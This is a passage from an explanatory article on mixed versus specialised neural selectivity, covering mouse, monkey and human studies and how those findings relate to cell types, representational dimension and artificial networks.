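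This also reduces the conflict with an older view of the cortex. Barrett and Miller (2026) argue that the cortex compresses sensory signals into fewer dimensions and discards detail the brain must later infer. A region could discard most of the detail and still keep the rest in a highly separable form.

### What one simple task can show

The mouse data provide little evidence about contexts in the sense used here. The block changes how likely the stimulus is to appear on each side, but a visible stimulus on the left requires the same turn in both blocks. A neuron that responds to both the block and the choice therefore mixes two variables without being used for two conflicting rules.

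The task also allows only four of the eight combinations of stimulus side, choice and outcome, because the mouse gets water only if its choice matches the side of the stimulus. In the linear theory of efficient codes, these four points are not spread widely enough for separate units to be optimal. The theory would therefore predict some mixing here, even if neurons separated the same variables in an environment where more combinations occurred.

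The Hirokawa result raises a similar problem. Posani and colleagues found no clusters in the mouse orbitofrontal cortex, but their task did not vary the size of the reward, which would make neurons specialised for value hard to find. Their regression also explained only 16% of the variance in single-trial activity on average, so the neurons might respond to other variables that it did not include.

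Other neuroscientists mostly reacted favourably, although some were close to the work. In The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories*, Anne Churchland, who helped produce the recordings and worked on the 2014 rat study, says a less structured brain would be easier to build because axons wouldn't need such precise targets. Benjamin Hayden, who took no part in the research, thinks neuroscientists might need to reconsider categories such as "value neurons", because his own group found that a diverse population handles risky choices. Fusi acknowledges that neurons might respond differently in emotional, real-world situations. His group is now working with Ueli Rutishauser's laboratory at Caltech to see whether the findings hold in people.

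### Mixed neurons that generalise across contexts

Silvia Bernardi and colleagues (2020) trained monkeys on a task with four images and two contexts, which made eight conditions. The monkeys learned whether to hold or release a button for each image, and whether a reward would follow. From time to time, the context switched without any signal, changing the correct responses and the outcomes, so the monkeys had to infer the current context from experience.

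The researchers recorded from the hippocampus and two areas of the prefrontal cortex. To test for generalisation, they trained a decoder to read one variable, such as expected reward, under some conditions and tested it under others. They also measured shattering dimensionality.

A perfectly disentangled code for three binary variables lets a decoder generalise, but a linear readout can reproduce only 7 of the 35 equal splits of the eight conditions. Bernardi and colleagues found that decoders for several variables worked under new conditions, and that a linear readout of the same neurons could also separate the conditions in many other ways. Networks trained by gradient descent developed similar representations.

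A small example shows how this is possible. Let a be the expected reward and c the context, each −1 or 1, and let the activity along three directions be (a, c, gac). The third coordinate represents the conjunction of the two variables, with strength g. A readout trained on a in context 1 adds the first coordinate to g times the third. When the reward is expected (a = 1), its output is 1 + g² in context 1 and 1 − g² in context −1.

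| Strength of conjunction (g) | Output in trained context | Output in other context | Cosine between the two contexts' directions for a | XOR possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | no |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.6 | yes |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | yes |

When g is 0.5, the readout still gives the right answer in the new context, though with a smaller margin, and another readout can compute XOR from the third direction. If we rotate the three directions so that each neuron carries some of all three, every neuron has mixed selectivity, but the numbers in the table don't change.

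The last row describes subspace modularity. The two contexts use perpendicular directions for the same variable, and the readout fails completely in the new context. Generalisation therefore requires the contexts to share directions to some extent. The monkey recordings are evidence that contexts reuse part of the population code, and evidence against complete separation of the variables that generalised.

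### Dimension and the number of cell types

Posani and colleagues reasoned from clusters to dimension, while Christopher Langdon and a co-author (2025) went in the other direction in *Embedding dimension of neural manifolds and the structure of mixed selectivity*, presented at COSYNE, a computational neuroscience conference. They proved that in a class of recurrent networks, the dimension of the population's firing rates determines the network's number of functional cell types. As the variance beyond the first n principal components shrinks to zero, the number of types converges to n.

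The result depends on the nonlinear function that turns a neuron's total input into a firing rate. If two signals, x and y, can each be positive or negative, the inputs x, y and x + y span only two dimensions, and adding other weighted sums of x and y would not change that. But ReLU(x), ReLU(y) and ReLU(x + y) span three dimensions, because they switch on at different boundaries and none of them is a weighted sum of the other two. In this example, each new mixture adds a dimension to the firing rates, so a population restricted to two dimensions can have only two kinds of response.

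Langdon and a co-author propose that random mixed selectivity arises only when activity is high-dimensional. They checked the theory's prediction by controlling the dimension of networks during training, and confirmed the theory in brain-wide recordings from mice.

A cell type in this theorem can depend on more than one variable. For example, ReLU(x + y) could define a type. The theorem concerns whether mixtures of variables form a few identifiable groups, which is structured mixed selectivity. It doesn't predict which variables each group will combine.

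An essay in The Transmitter distinguishes two meanings of "dimension". Embedding dimension is the number of directions that activity spans, and intrinsic dimension is the number of variables needed to specify a position within that activity. A circle has an intrinsic dimension of one but spans two directions, and a more twisted loop could span many more. Findings of low-dimensional and high-dimensional activity can therefore both be correct. Langdon's theorem concerns the embedding dimension, so a population that represents just one variable could still contain many cell types.

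### Human visual cortex at a coarser scale

Evidence from people comes mostly from brain scans, as in the study by Flesch and colleagues. Each measurement in a scan combines the activity of very many neurons. Parts of the human visual cortex respond most strongly to faces, bodies or scenes. *Multidimensional Feature Tuning in Category Selective Areas of Human Visual Cortex* (2026) reports finer divisions within these areas. In a body-selective area, for example, separate clusters responded to different body parts, and a face-selective area also contained clusters tuned to features other than faces.

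Others doubt that such areas are modules. *Rethinking category-selectivity in human visual cortex* (2025) argues that much of the evidence comes from selectively chosen stimuli, and that these regions reflect overlapping codes for many dimensions that matter for behaviour. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2025) found reliable information in as many dimensions as the scans could measure, far more than brain maps can display. Scholte and de Haan (2026), in *Beyond binding*, take a middle position, describing specialisation as a local strengthening of certain responses within broadly overlapping, mixed populations.

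None of these scans can show whether the individual neurons in a patch that responds mainly to hands have pure or mixed selectivity. In the mouse cortex, neurons form clusters between regions but few within them, so a cortex organized into distinct regions doesn't necessarily have the same order inside each region.

### What carries over to artificial networks

The relation between clusters and dimension carries over most directly to artificial networks, because it follows from the table of responses, whether the rows are neurons or units. Researchers can also apply the same clustering and generalisation tests to a hidden layer. The mouse results suggest testing each layer separately as well as the whole network, since pooling layers can create clusters that no single layer contains.

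The trend from specialised to mixed neurons may not hold in artificial networks. In the mouse cortex, the clusters were in the areas closest to the senses, whereas several of the artificial networks described earlier had shared early layers and more separation in later ones. However, cortical regions and network layers are not equivalent, and the variables also differed.

Brain recordings also can't confirm the neural race theory, which describes gradient descent from small random weights. Evolution and earlier experience shape a mouse's brain before it starts a laboratory task, and neuroscientists don't know whether mice learn by anything like gradient descent. Recordings made after training show the result of learning but not which solution grew fastest.

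Groups of neurons may reflect differences between cells that existed before the animal learned the task. Before training, the units in most models differ only in their random weights. By contrast, Sheng and colleagues (2025) report in *Computational specialization of cortical cell types* that surveys of the cortex have identified hundreds to thousands of cell types that differ in their molecules, shape and electrical behaviour. The value-coding neurons that Hirokawa and colleagues identified shared a projection to the striatum, which may have influenced their role before the rats encountered the task. Posani and colleagues would like to match functional groups to molecular cell types, but they told The Transmitter that the tools for this don't yet exist.
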